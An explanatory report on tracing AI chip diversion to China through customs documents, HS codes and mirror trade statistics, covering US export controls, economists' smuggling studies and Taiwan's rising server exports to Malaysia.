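# Customs records, mirror trade statistics and AI chip smuggling routes

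## What records does an AI chip leave when it crosses a border?

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of them, has its chips made mainly in Taiwan. Customers usually buy the chips inside an AI server, a computer that commonly holds eight of them. The server or its parts may cross several borders before anyone uses it. At each border, someone must declare the shipment's contents, value and destination to customs. Investigators and researchers use these declarations, and the commercial papers that travel with the goods, to trace AI chips. Governments also add up the declarations and publish the totals as trade statistics.

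Most of this tracing serves export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods to certain countries, buyers or uses. Its aim is to catch diversion, the sending of goods to a destination or user other than the one declared or permitted. If governments ever agreed to limit or declare their stocks of AI chips, they might also use customs records to check each other's declarations. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, expect that methods developed for export controls could help to monitor such an agreement. They add that inspectors can confirm that a data centre holds the right chips only if they have a record of which chips should be there.

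### The US controls, 2022 to 2026

The controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs them, released a rule that covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the data link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later, BIS restricted those chips too with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia next offered the weaker H20. BIS first made Nvidia apply for a licence to sell it and then, in August 2025, approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the stronger H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case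 review.

That concession covers only chips exported from the United States. An application to send an H200 to China from a third country still faces a presumption of denial. Licensed H200s made in Taiwan therefore enter the United States first, where the importer pays a 25% tariff and an independent laboratory tests them before they go to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). An H200 that reaches China from Malaysia or Singapore very probably has no licence.

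Until November 2026, whether exporters needed a licence to ship AI chips to Southeast Asia depended on the buyer. Since 17 November 2023 they have needed one to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is, a rule BIS repeated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Other buyers in Singapore or Malaysia needed none, provided that the chips were not bound for China. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS cited the risk of diversion when it imposed a licence requirement on 19 November 2026 for AI chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an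 exception for recipients that have a US headquarters or parent. Since July 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there have been able to receive AI chips without a licence, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

The November rule also covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had held since 2009 that such renting was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new licence requirement starts at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. This threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Customs records don't cover this remote access,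 because no goods move when a customer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Johor.

### One server, three borders

Suppose a company in Malaysia orders a server with eight H100s from a reseller in Singapore, and a builder assembles it in California. This is one of many routes, since builders also assemble servers in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere.

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Nvidia's processors and packages them with memory, and a contract manufacturer mounts eight of them on a board. The board is then flown to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or HPE. For this first border crossing, the seller writes a commercial invoice listing the parties, the goods and the price. The airline or a freight forwarder (a firm that arranges transport for others) issues an air waybill, the transport document for air cargo; the equivalent at sea is the bill of lading. The exporter files an export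 declaration with Taiwanese customs. When the board lands in the United States, the builder or its customs broker files an import declaration with U.S. Customs and Border Protection, stating the goods' classification, value and origin.

The finished server now passes through distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a handful of large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which seldom sell to end customers and mainly supply smaller resellers around the world. The shipment to the Singapore reseller needs a new invoice and waybill. It also needs a US filing called Electronic Export Information, which the exporter or its forwarder submits through the government's Automated Export System before the goods leave. The filing includes the value, the export-control classification, the consignee and the country of ultimate destination, and the system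 returns a transaction number as proof. The exporter may also ask for an end-user statement, in which the buyer names the organisation that will use the server and describes the purpose.

At the third border, between Singapore and Malaysia, the reseller prepares another invoice and transport document and files a Singaporean export declaration, and the buyer files a Malaysian import declaration. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required a permit before such hardware leaves the country again. Nobody files anything in the United States, because Electronic Export Information covers only departures from the United States, but American export law still applies to the server wherever it goes and whoever owns it. A server assembled in Taiwan and flown straight to Singapore never generates such a filing, although its chips fall under the same controls.

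| Document | Who fills it in | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial invoice | Seller | Buyer, forwarder, and customs in both countries |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | Carrier or freight forwarder, on the shipper's instructions | Shipper, carrier, consignee, and customs |
| Electronic Export Information | Exporter or its forwarder | BIS, the US Census Bureau, and US customs |
| Import declaration | Importer or its customs broker | Customs and the statistics office of the importing country |
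| End-user statement | Buyer | The exporter, and BIS with a licence application or on request |

Nobody on this list sees the whole journey. Malaysian customs has no routine access to the American filing, and BIS has none to the Malaysian declaration. The parties can also be hard to identify. When a forwarder combines several customers' cargo, the airline's waybill may name the forwarder instead of the seller, who then appears only on a second waybill that the forwarder issues. None of the five documents ordinarily includes the chips' serial numbers. All five rely on information declared by parties with a stake in the shipment, and smugglers falsify that information.

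The paper trail weakens further with each resale. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it intends to divert them, though they must ask questions if a transaction shows warning signs. Foreign resellers are liable under US law, but an auditor would need access to company records abroad to check their papers. Avellar and Grunewald think this may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. They also could not establish how systematically BIS reviews even the documents it has clear authority to review.

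### HS codes

Every customs declaration classifies the goods by HS code, a number from the Harmonized System, the international product list that the World Customs Organization maintains. The first four digits are the heading and the next two are the subheading. Nearly every trading country uses the same six digits. Countries may add more digits, and the United States uses ten in total. Four subheadings matter for AI hardware, and each also covers many ordinary goods.

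Servers mostly fall under heading 8471, for computers and their units. In *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), US customs agreed that one of Nvidia's largest machines, the GB300 NVL72, belongs in 8471.50, for processing units, under the full US number 8471.50.0150. The machine is a rack of 72 AI chips in 18 trays. *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2019) had assigned the same number to a computer circuit board, so even the most detailed US trade figures under that number can't be used to tell the two products apart.

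Some server equipment falls under 8471.80, a residual class for other computer units. HMRC, the British tax authority, used it in *Information for ruling 600009062* (2023) for a card and cable kit that works with video recording and playback equipment.

Accelerator cards and boards not yet installed in a server usually count as computer parts, under tariff code 8473.30. US customs classified a rack-mounted AI accelerator there in *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) and gave an external graphics unit the same ten-digit number in *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025). Honest parties can also disagree about the right code, as in *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (Wang, 2026), a US Court of International Trade case about an Nvidia cryptocurrency-mining board built around the same chip design as the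 A100. Customs had accepted 8473.30 when the boards arrived, but the government's lawyers argued in court for 8543.90, which covers parts of miscellaneous electrical machines. The judge kept the boards in 8473.30, under a ten-digit number that also covers boards for drawing images on a computer screen.

A processor that has not yet been mounted on a board falls under customs code 8542.31, which covers processors and controllers, including those used in phones, cars and washing machines.

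A chip can therefore change codes on its way to the customer, from 8542.31 to 8473.30 to 8471.50, as manufacturers build it into something larger. It can also cross two borders under the same code. The trays of the GB300 rack entered Mexico from Taiwan as 8471.50, and the finished rack entered the United States under the same code, so adding up the two countries' imports counts the same chips twice.

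HS codes were too coarse for the US government's own purposes when it decided to tax the H200 in January 2026, because none of them identifies that chip specifically. Under U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), importers start from 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 and then apply a technical test. The 25% duty applies only to products whose processing performance and memory bandwidth fall within one of two narrow bands. Goods outside the bands go on a separate tariff line, and further lines exempt chips for particular uses, such as gaming, personal computing or large American data centres. An importer who fills in these lines correctly creates a far more informative record than an HS code alone. However, the lines exist only for imports into the United States, and most diverted chips have no reason to enter the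 country more than once.

### What reaches the published figures

A statistics office adds up each month's customs declarations by HS code and partner country, then publishes the total value and often the number of units or the weight. These totals leave out company names, which appear in shipment records along with each consignment's description, value and date. Most customs authorities keep shipment records confidential, although some countries' records reach commercial databases. The United States releases manifest data for arriving ships but not for aircraft, and most AI servers travel by air because they are valuable and urgently needed.

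Whether a shipment counts in a country's trade totals depends on what happens to the goods there. In the example, the Singapore reseller takes the server through customs, so Singapore counts an import. When the reseller sends it on to Malaysia without substantially changing it, Singapore counts a re-export. Re-exports are part of a country's export total. Singapore and Hong Kong, which handle a lot of foreign goods, also publish re-exports separately from exports of their own products.

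The forwarder could have lawfully avoided both entries. If the crate stays aboard during a stopover at Changi airport, it is in transit. If handlers move it from one aircraft to another without clearing it for import, customs officers call that transshipment, though people also use the word loosely for any shipment that reaches its destination through a third country. Most statistics offices base their methods on United Nations guidelines, which exclude goods that only pass through in either way. Singapore's published trade statistics would then not include the server, but the airline, the forwarder and quite possibly Singapore customs would still have a record of the crate.

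Countries differ in how they count imports that pass through free zones, which are areas, often beside a port or airport, where a company can store or process foreign goods without paying import duty. Some count goods when they arrive in the zone, others only when they leave it for the domestic market. The United States publishes both counts, as "general imports" and "imports for consumption". In the Atlas Power case, the company brought four shipments of mining boards from China into an American zone in October and November 2021 and declared them for consumption within the same two months. If it had sent them abroad from the zone instead, they would have appeared only in general imports.

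The partner country in the figures also needs careful interpretation. Export statistics generally record the last destination known to the exporter, while import statistics record the country of origin. In the GB300 ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection decided that assembly in Mexico had not turned the Taiwanese trays into a new product and that the rack's origin for trade duties remained Taiwan. A rack that arrives from Mexico can therefore count as an import from Taiwan. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, but trade statistics list it as a separate partner, so a search for chips sent to "China" misses every server whose declared destination was Hong Kong.

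## When does a gap between two countries' trade figures point to smuggling?

For most goods that cross a border, the exporting and importing countries each keep a record. Mirror statistics are these two records set side by side. If the importing country records much less than the exporting country, some of the goods may have gone elsewhere.

In 1964 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati compared Turkey's trade figures with those of its trading partners to estimate customs fraud. Customs administrations now use this method to choose which imports to audit, according to *The Use of Mirror Data by Customs Administrations* (Geourjon, Laporte and Montagnat-Rentier, 2023), the International Monetary Fund's guide to it. One African administration reported that 15% of the unpaid duties it recovered after clearance came from audits that began with a discrepancy between the two sets of figures. According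 to the guide, however, a discrepancy is only a reason to investigate. Most of the work is finding its cause, and only a formal customs check can establish fraud.

### The mirror gap

The simplest measure subtracts what should have arrived from what the importing country recorded:

G = M − X(1 + c)

Here X is the exporting country's figure for a product over some period, M is the importing country's figure for the same product and period, and c is the cost of freight and insurance as a share of the export value. The term c is needed because most countries value exports "free on board", at the point where the goods leave, and imports with freight and insurance added. The result, G, is the mirror gap, which is negative when recorded imports are lower than recorded exports after this adjustment and positive when they are higher.

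Researchers usually compare logarithms instead:

g = ln M − ln X

A difference in logarithms is roughly a percentage difference, so products with little trade count as much as products with a lot. If freight is a steady share of the price, transport costs add a constant, ln(1 + c), which cancels out when researchers compare products or years. Zero has no logarithm, so some researchers add one to both figures before taking logs. Some also subtract in the other direction, which reverses the sign.

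Geourjon and colleagues warn against looking only at products that both countries recorded. They also look for "lost exports", which appear only in the exporting country's figures, and "orphan imports", which appear only in the importing country's. They recommend comparing six-digit subheadings, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a broader total. For example, if an importer declares $5 million of servers as printers, the two countries' totals for all machinery still match.

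### Innocent causes

**Valuation.** Freight adds little to the price of an AI server, which is expensive for its weight, but c is still an estimate. Exchange rates also add error, because Taiwanese customs converts values at a rate it resets every ten days and the importing country may use another. A reseller's margin can matter more than freight or exchange rates. If a Taiwanese builder sells a server to a reseller in Singapore but flies it straight to the reseller's customer in Malaysia, Taiwan may record the builder's price while Malaysia records the higher price the customer paid.

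**Timing** can create a gap without any smuggling. A server that leaves on 30 June may clear customs at its destination in July. This hardly matters when trade is steady, because last month's late arrivals make up for this month's. If trade is growing fast, last month's late arrivals are too few to do so, and the importing country's figures lag behind. The delay can last weeks or months if the goods wait in a bonded warehouse, where the importer can store them before paying duty.

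The most troublesome cause of a gap between two countries' figures is that countries record exports by last known destination and imports by country of origin. The United Nations, which runs the UN Comtrade database of trade statistics, considers import figures generally more reliable, because exporters may not know the final destination and customs officers check origin to apply tariffs.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of semiconductors sent from the United States to Mexico. In 2024 the two countries' figures for this trade differed by about $10.2 billion. Many of the chips were made elsewhere and re-exported from the United States. The United States recorded these as exports to Mexico, but Mexico recorded them as imports from the country that made them. A Taiwanese chip on this route creates a negative gap between the United States and Mexico (recorded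 exports exceed imports) and a positive one between Taiwan and Mexico (recorded imports exceed exports), even though every declaration is true.

Trade hubs make such gaps more common. Re-exports make up about 90% of Hong Kong's exports, and computers are among the main goods. Only about 30% of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports to the United Nations, and about 20% also report the origin. The OECD tries to correct the figures in its Balanced International Merchandise Trade Statistics. Where a country reports the origin of its re-exports, the OECD reassigns them to the producing country. Where the origin is missing, it infers the most likely one from other trade. Where a country reports no re-exports, it looks for matching gaps like those in the Mexican example. It then reconciles the two countries' remaining figures into one. The resulting dataset is useful for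 research on supply chains but poor for detecting smuggling, because a diverted shipment can leave the same pair of gaps as a lawful re-export, and the OECD's adjustments remove both.

**Different trade systems.** The rules for counting goods in free zones and bonded warehouses differ between countries and can change over time. Taiwan has included goods re-exported from bonded warehouses in its trade statistics only since 2016, according to its customs administration's *About Trade Statistics*. For 2001 to 2013, two Taiwanese agencies publish figures compiled on different systems, so a researcher who uses the wrong series can create a gap between Taiwan's figures and those of its partners.

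Two customs offices can classify the same board under different codes. The board then appears as an export with no matching import under one code and as an import with no matching export under the other. The Atlas Power dispute showed that such a disagreement is possible even within one government.

**Suppressed data.** Statistics offices may withhold a figure that would reveal one company's business. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Asymmetry Analysis of International Merchandise Trade Statistics for Malaysia* cites confidentiality as a cause of gaps between countries' trade figures, because the published data then omit some tariff codes. Figures are more likely to be withheld for products with few traders, such as AI servers.

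UN Comtrade lists Taiwan's figures under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified" (code 490), as its help pages explain, so a search for Taiwan finds nothing. That category could in principle include other unspecified Asian territories. Chip researchers can avoid the problem for Taiwan's exports by using Taiwan's own customs database, but they still need code 490 to find Taiwan as a partner in other countries' reports.

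The causes of a gap can change suddenly. Peters, in *China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, found that from 2010 to 2019 the United States recorded on average about 14% more imports from China than China recorded as exports to the United States. From 2020 the gap reversed, and the United States recorded about 3.5% less than China did. American tariffs, pandemic disruption, relocated factories and gradual changes in measurement could all have contributed, and mirror data alone cannot separate their effects. The reversal is almost invisible in the total for 2018 to 2024, because the positive and negative years largely cancel out, leaving a gap of only 1.3%.

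China's customs agency reports a much larger trade surplus than the country's balance-of-payments statistics show, and some economists had blamed false customs declarations. Peters used mirror data mainly to rule this explanation out. The total mirror gap with nine large trading partners shrank from about $74 billion in 2018 to about $10 billion in 2024, while the difference between the two Chinese series widened. He excluded Hong Kong because its re-exports would have made the comparison meaningless.

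### A worked example

Suppose that one country reports exporting $1,000 million of servers to another in June. All the numbers here are invented. Freight and insurance add 1%, so the importing country should record $1,010 million. It records $700 million:

G = 700 − 1,000 × 1.01 = −310

In logarithms, after allowing for freight, the gap is ln(700/1,010), or about −0.37. Servers worth $310 million seem to have vanished.

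The analyst then looks for ordinary explanations. A large batch that left in late June and cleared customs in July accounts for $150 million of the gap. Another $100 million went to a third country after the buyer lawfully changed the delivery address in transit, and that country's import figures show a matching surplus. That leaves $60 million.

A $60 million gap in two countries' figures for server trade could represent 200 diverted AI servers at $300,000 each. At eight chips to a server, that is 1,600 chips, which would be a serious case of diversion. The same gap could also arise with no goods missing, if the exporter's broker entered 60,000 laptops at $1,000 each under the code for servers and the importer's broker used the correct code.

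The analyst can test the laptop explanation by looking for an unexplained $60 million under the importing country's code for portable computers. Comparing quantities also helps, because a gap of 60,000 units is too large to be 200 servers. This comparison requires both countries to report in the same units, but one may publish the number of machines and the other their weight.

The remainder is also sensitive to the assumptions behind it. If freight added 2% instead of 1%, another $10 million would be missing, equivalent to 33 servers. If the estimates for timing and rerouting were each 24% too low, nothing would be missing. A remainder of 6% of the trade is easily within the errors of the corrections that produced it, so a gap of this size in a single month would justify little more than asking the exporter for delivery records.

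### What economists have found with the method

Successful studies of smuggling test whether gaps are larger where someone has more to gain from lying. They seldom rely on the size of a gap.

In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Fisman and Wei compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong in 1998, when Chinese import tax rates varied widely between products. They measured the gap as the logarithm of exports minus the logarithm of imports, so a larger gap meant more missing imports. Across 1,663 products, each additional percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 3% larger (the coefficient was 2.93).

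They then added the average tax on similar products, those with the same first four digits of the HS code. A product's gap was larger when similar products were taxed more lightly, which suggests that importers were relabelling goods to use the lower-taxed codes. In 1996, for example, the gap for the most heavily taxed types of furniture was 64% larger than for the most lightly taxed. In 1997 China taxed all furniture at the same rate, and the difference fell to about 3%.

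In this study, China typically recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded as exports of its own products. This is the opposite of what smuggling would produce, so the total alone would have shown no missing imports. Fisman and Wei attribute the excess to Chinese customs officers who mistook some re-exports for Hong Kong goods, which is plausible because Hong Kong's re-exports to China were more than five times its own exports. These mistakes did not hide the link between gaps and taxes. A product was taxed at the same rate whether or not it was a re-export, so there was no reason for the mistakes to vary with the rate. But taxes explained only about a quarter of the variation in gaps, even after averaging across products with the same rate, so other causes could easily matter more for any one product.

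*Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2007) examined Hong Kong's role as a hub by measuring the share of other economies' exports to China that passed through it between 1996 and 2001. China charged the same tariff on direct and indirect shipments, so honest traders had no tariff reason to go through Hong Kong. Yet for each extra percentage point of tariff, the share going through Hong Kong was 0.29 percentage points higher. The effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.17 points when the same products were followed over time, which removes lasting differences between goods. It disappeared for goods that most importers could bring in duty-free.

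On the larger estimate, evasion explained about a quarter of the trade through Hong Kong. The rest had other causes, such as cheaper transport and the skill of Hong Kong's middlemen in matching buyers with sellers. Fisman and colleagues inferred evasion's share from a pattern and did not observe any evasion directly. VoxChina's *Exports in Disguise*, on rerouting during the US–China trade war, makes the same point about this study and others that rely on trade totals between countries.

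Antiques resemble AI chips more closely, because the law restricts exporting them but mostly not importing them. Most countries require a permit to take old cultural objects abroad. The United States charges no tariff on them, seldom treats them as contraband, and may seize objects that an importer declares falsely. A smuggler moving antiques from Egypt to New York therefore has good reason to hide them from Egyptian customs but declare them accurately to US customs.

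In *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling*, Fisman and Wei (2009) compared American imports of art with the exports reported by 162 countries from 1996 to 2005. The gap, meaning the excess of imports over reported exports, was larger for countries with more corruption, where bribing a customs officer is presumably easier. The correlation between corruption and the gap was 0.52 in 2000. In the main regressions, a one-point rise in a corruption index was associated with an increase of roughly 1.4 to 1.65 in the logarithmic gap. The effect was stronger for countries whose art was among the highlights of New York's Metropolitan Museum, a rough sign that they had more objects worth smuggling.

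Poor record-keeping in corrupt countries could have produced the same correlation, so Fisman and Wei repeated the analysis with toys, which also enter the United States free of tariffs but which nobody needs to smuggle out. Corruption made no difference to the gap for toys. But when they compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of corruption on the antiques gap was small and statistically insignificant, perhaps because corruption ratings barely changed.

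They also declined to estimate how many antiques people smuggle. For all kinds of goods, American imports generally exceed other countries' reported exports, so the gap for antiques includes an unknown amount of ordinary error. Acciai, Belloni and colleagues have since applied the method to Italian cultural goods from 1994 to 2023 and found many objects in other countries' import records that were missing from Italy's export records. They too treat the gap as a signal of possible illicit trade.

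The best recent evidence on restricted technology concerns Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union and the United Kingdom banned many exports to Russia, and their exports to some of its neighbours jumped. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares these exports with the imports that Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan reported. The figures matched closely from 2017 to 2021, but in 2022 the ratio of imports to exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. More than $2 billion of goods went missing each year, probably while crossing Russia by land. For one type of vehicle part, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had previously recorded between 89% and 110% of what European exporters declared, but in 2022 they recorded 30%.

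The economists simultaneously compared trade before and after the sanctions, in these three countries and in others, and in sanctioned and unsanctioned goods. The ratio fell for all kinds of goods, but by about a further 30% for sanctioned industrial goods and a further 18% for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Trade with India, which has no land border with Russia's customs union, showed no similar change. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, losses of those goods shrank relative to losses of unsanctioned goods. It is hard to think of an accounting change that would produce all of these results.

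Even here, the gap reflected only part of the evasion. Missing goods made up around half of the abnormal increase in exports to the three countries. Much of the rest probably reached those countries, was correctly recorded as imports there and then went on to Russia, leaving no gap on the first leg. Chupilkin and colleagues inferred this second route from a rise in the three countries' exports to Russia. The figures also did not show who the traders were or exactly which goods they moved, and they excluded anything that smugglers hid from both customs offices.

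### Who has reason to lie about a chip

Most customs research assumes that the importer lies. Geourjon and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, on the grounds that importers pay the duties and exporters usually gain little from a false declaration. Export controls reverse these incentives. Someone on the selling side has to hide the Chinese destination or customer from the authorities that could stop the shipment. The buyer in China can often describe the server accurately, because Chinese customs does not enforce American export law.

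That would not make every Chinese import declaration reliable. A buyer might understate the price to save value-added tax, or describe the goods vaguely to protect a supplier whose business depends on secrecy. If China itself restricted a chip, the buyer would have to deceive Chinese customs as well. But when the importer tells the truth, diverted chips should produce the same kind of gap as smuggled antiques, with China recording more imports than the producing country recorded as exports to China.

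The rules on origin make such a surplus hard to interpret. A server built in Taiwan should appear in China's figures as an import from Taiwan whether it was diverted through Malaysia or lawfully re-exported through Hong Kong, so the surplus would include both kinds of shipment.

Whether a false customs declaration creates a gap in the trade figures depends on what it misstates and who else repeats the misstatement. The table below is for a server made in and exported from Taiwan, and leaves out the innocent causes described above.

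| False declaration | What happens to the server | Effect on the trade figures |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter names Malaysia as the destination | It goes to China, where the buyer declares it correctly | Too few imports in Malaysia and too many in China |
| A Malaysian buyer hides its Chinese customer | It enters Malaysia and later leaves for China, with a correct customs declaration at each border | No gap between Taiwan and Malaysia; the second leg looks like an ordinary re-export |
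| A Malaysian buyer hides its Chinese customer | It stays in a Malaysian data centre | No gap |
| The exporter calls it a printer, but the importer calls it a server | It reaches the declared country | Too many imported servers and too few imported printers, with no gap in the combined total |
| The exporter and importer both call it a printer | It reaches the declared country | No gap under either code |
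| The exporter calls it an ordinary server, but the importer calls it an AI server | It reaches the declared country | No gap, because both kinds of server share a code |
| The exporter declares nothing, but the importer declares a server | It reaches China | Too many imports in China |
| Neither side declares anything | It reaches China | No gap |

Mirror statistics are best for detecting a false destination, but they cannot reveal a false end user because trade statistics do not include end users. This limits their use in Southeast Asia, where a company can import servers openly and conceal only what it plans to do with them. The exporting and importing countries' figures for that shipment will then agree, so researchers have to look for a later shipment out of the importing country.

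Matching trade figures do not rule out smuggling, because the exporter and importer can give the same false description of the goods. Customs officials in both countries may work from the same commercial invoice, so one false invoice can produce two matching false declarations. If a smuggler declares $3 million of AI servers as printers when they leave Singapore, and the buyer also declares them as printers when they arrive in Hong Kong, Singapore's printer exports and Hong Kong's printer imports both rise by $3 million, and the gap for servers remains zero.

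Prices can sometimes help detect smuggling when the gap does not. If the smuggler describes the goods as printers but declares their true value, the average price of a printer on that route will jump. The smuggler can prevent this by also declaring a lower value, and prices can change for innocent reasons. European sanctions on luxury goods for Russia, for example, apply only above certain prices. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the average price of such exports fell by around 30% relative to other goods. Some exporters may have understated their prices, but others probably switched to cheaper products that were still legal.

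The study designs that worked for antiques and Russia can also be applied to AI chips, though this is harder. The controls began in October 2022, so the years before and after can be compared. Laptops could serve as the comparison product, as toys did for antiques, because they are traded between many of the same countries and rarely need an export licence. If a gap opened for servers but not for laptops, sloppy customs work would be a less likely explanation.

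However, Fisman and Wei could compare more than a thousand products with different tax rates, whereas AI hardware falls mainly under four broad subheadings. Demand for AI servers also rose rapidly around the world after 2022. Such a boom widens the timing gap and sends more lawful re-exports through hubs, far more for servers than for laptops. A gap that appeared only for servers, and only after the controls began, could therefore still have arisen without smuggling.

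## What do national trade figures show for AI chips and servers?

Taiwan recorded $3.4 million of computer exports to Malaysia in March 2023, about $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported these figures and raised the possibility that some of the hardware was going on to China. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported a new record of $2.74 billion for April 2025.

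### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

These numbers come from more than one series. Tom's Hardware described its three March figures as exports under heading 8471, which covers laptops and tablets as well as servers. But Lennart Heim, the computing-policy researcher who drew attention to them, referred to code 84718 (8471.80), the residual class for other computer units. Heim's code is more plausible, because $3.4 million would be very little for a country of about 34 million people to spend in a month on all kinds of computers from Taiwan.

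The April figure was published without an HS code. TrendForce and Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* both called the goods GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI), but no HS code covers GPUs alone. Both relied on an X user, @kakashiii111, who compiled the numbers from Taiwanese data. Their headlines referred to Malaysian imports, although Taiwan recorded the figures as exports.

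| Month | Computer systems (Heim) | GPUs (X user) | Computer systems (as TrendForce reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $3.4 million | about $56 million, implied by a reported 3,400% rise | – |
| March 2024 | $402 million | – | $161 million |
| January 2025 | – | $1.12 billion | – |
| February 2025 | – | $627 million | – |
| March 2025 | $1.87 billion | $1.96 billion | $2.40 billion |
| April 2025 | – | $2.74 billion | – |

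One code covering more goods than another would not by itself explain the disagreement, because TrendForce's figure is higher than Heim's for March 2025 but lower for March 2024. For 2024 as a whole, TrendForce reported $4.88 billion, but Fudzilla (2025) reported that $3.4 billion of shipments in two months of 2025 had exceeded the 2024 total. Still, TrendForce's and Heim's figures both show at least a fourfold rise from March 2024 to March 2025.

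Laptops cannot explain an increase this large, because $1.87 billion in a month would equal almost 1.9 million laptops at $1,000 each. Much of the hardware was therefore probably for AI. It seems that few of the chips were shipped as loose cards, since Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under heading 8473, which covers computer parts, were only $27 million in March 2023, $15 million in March 2024 and $61 million in March 2025.

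The readily available figures for 2026 cover Taiwan's exports to the whole world. *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that these exports reached $574.3 billion from January to August, 44.2% more than a year earlier, and that data-processing machines made up 33.5% of them. That is about $24 billion of machines a month. August was a record month for Taiwan's exports, and *Taiwan’s Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia’s E&E Sector* (Business Today, 2026) attributed the growth mainly to demand for AI hardware and semiconductors. With exports growing this fast, shipments to Malaysia could pass the April 2025 record without anything unusual happening there, so Malaysia's share of Taiwan's computer exports would be more informative than the dollar amount.

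### Why shipments to Malaysia rose

The argument for smuggling rests mainly on timing. Tom's Hardware noted that Taiwan's exports jumped in December 2023, shortly after the United States restricted the A800 and H800. Chinese companies could no longer buy these chips lawfully, and some may have turned to intermediaries in Malaysia. But the restrictions also gave them a reason to rent computing power abroad, which was lawful, and shipments of servers to data centres with Chinese tenants would have raised Taiwan's exports at the same time.

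Data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from 10 megawatts in early 2021 to more than 1,500 by 2024, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank cited in Beven's Economist article *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all set up there, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented capacity.

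A rough calculation shows Johor could plausibly have housed the hardware. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia from January to April 2025 came to $6.45 billion in the X user's series. At an assumed $250,000 each, that would be about 26,000 AI servers, which would draw about 260 megawatts at 10 kilowatts apiece, before cooling. But Knight Frank's total includes data centres still under construction or only planned, so it does not establish that enough were ready for servers in April 2025.

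Investment in Malaysian data centres was also similar in size to the recorded shipments. Malaysia attracted more than $25 billion of this investment in 18 months, according to The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. That is about $1.4 billion a month, compared with recorded shipments of $1.6 billion a month in early 2025, although some of the investment must have paid for land, buildings and power.

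Malaysia also builds servers. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023 and added a motherboard line in 2024. TrendForce (2025) reported that Super Micro's new capacity there began shipping at the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Taiwan records the boards and trays it sells these factories as exports to Malaysia, even if every finished rack goes to an American customer. If each of Super Micro's racks held just two AI servers at $250,000 each, a month of full production would be worth $2.5 billion, nearly as much as the April record. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the factory may run well below capacity and fill many racks with ordinary servers. Malaysia's exports of finished servers to countries other than China would be better evidence.

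Buyers may also have been rushing to import chips before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun limiting how many Malaysia could receive. In the X user's series, exports tripled between February and March and rose another 40% in April, which is consistent with a rush. Heim suggested this explanation, along with processing in Malaysia before shipment elsewhere.

A rush to beat the deadline cannot explain the earlier growth. Exports had reached $402 million in March 2024, ten months before the United States issued the rule. In January 2025 they were $1.12 billion, eight times the figure for a year earlier, and customers had probably ordered most of that before the rule came out. If the deadline drove the spring increase, shipments should have fallen after BIS abandoned the rule in May. Most published accounts of the series stop at the April record, so they cannot be used to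 test this.

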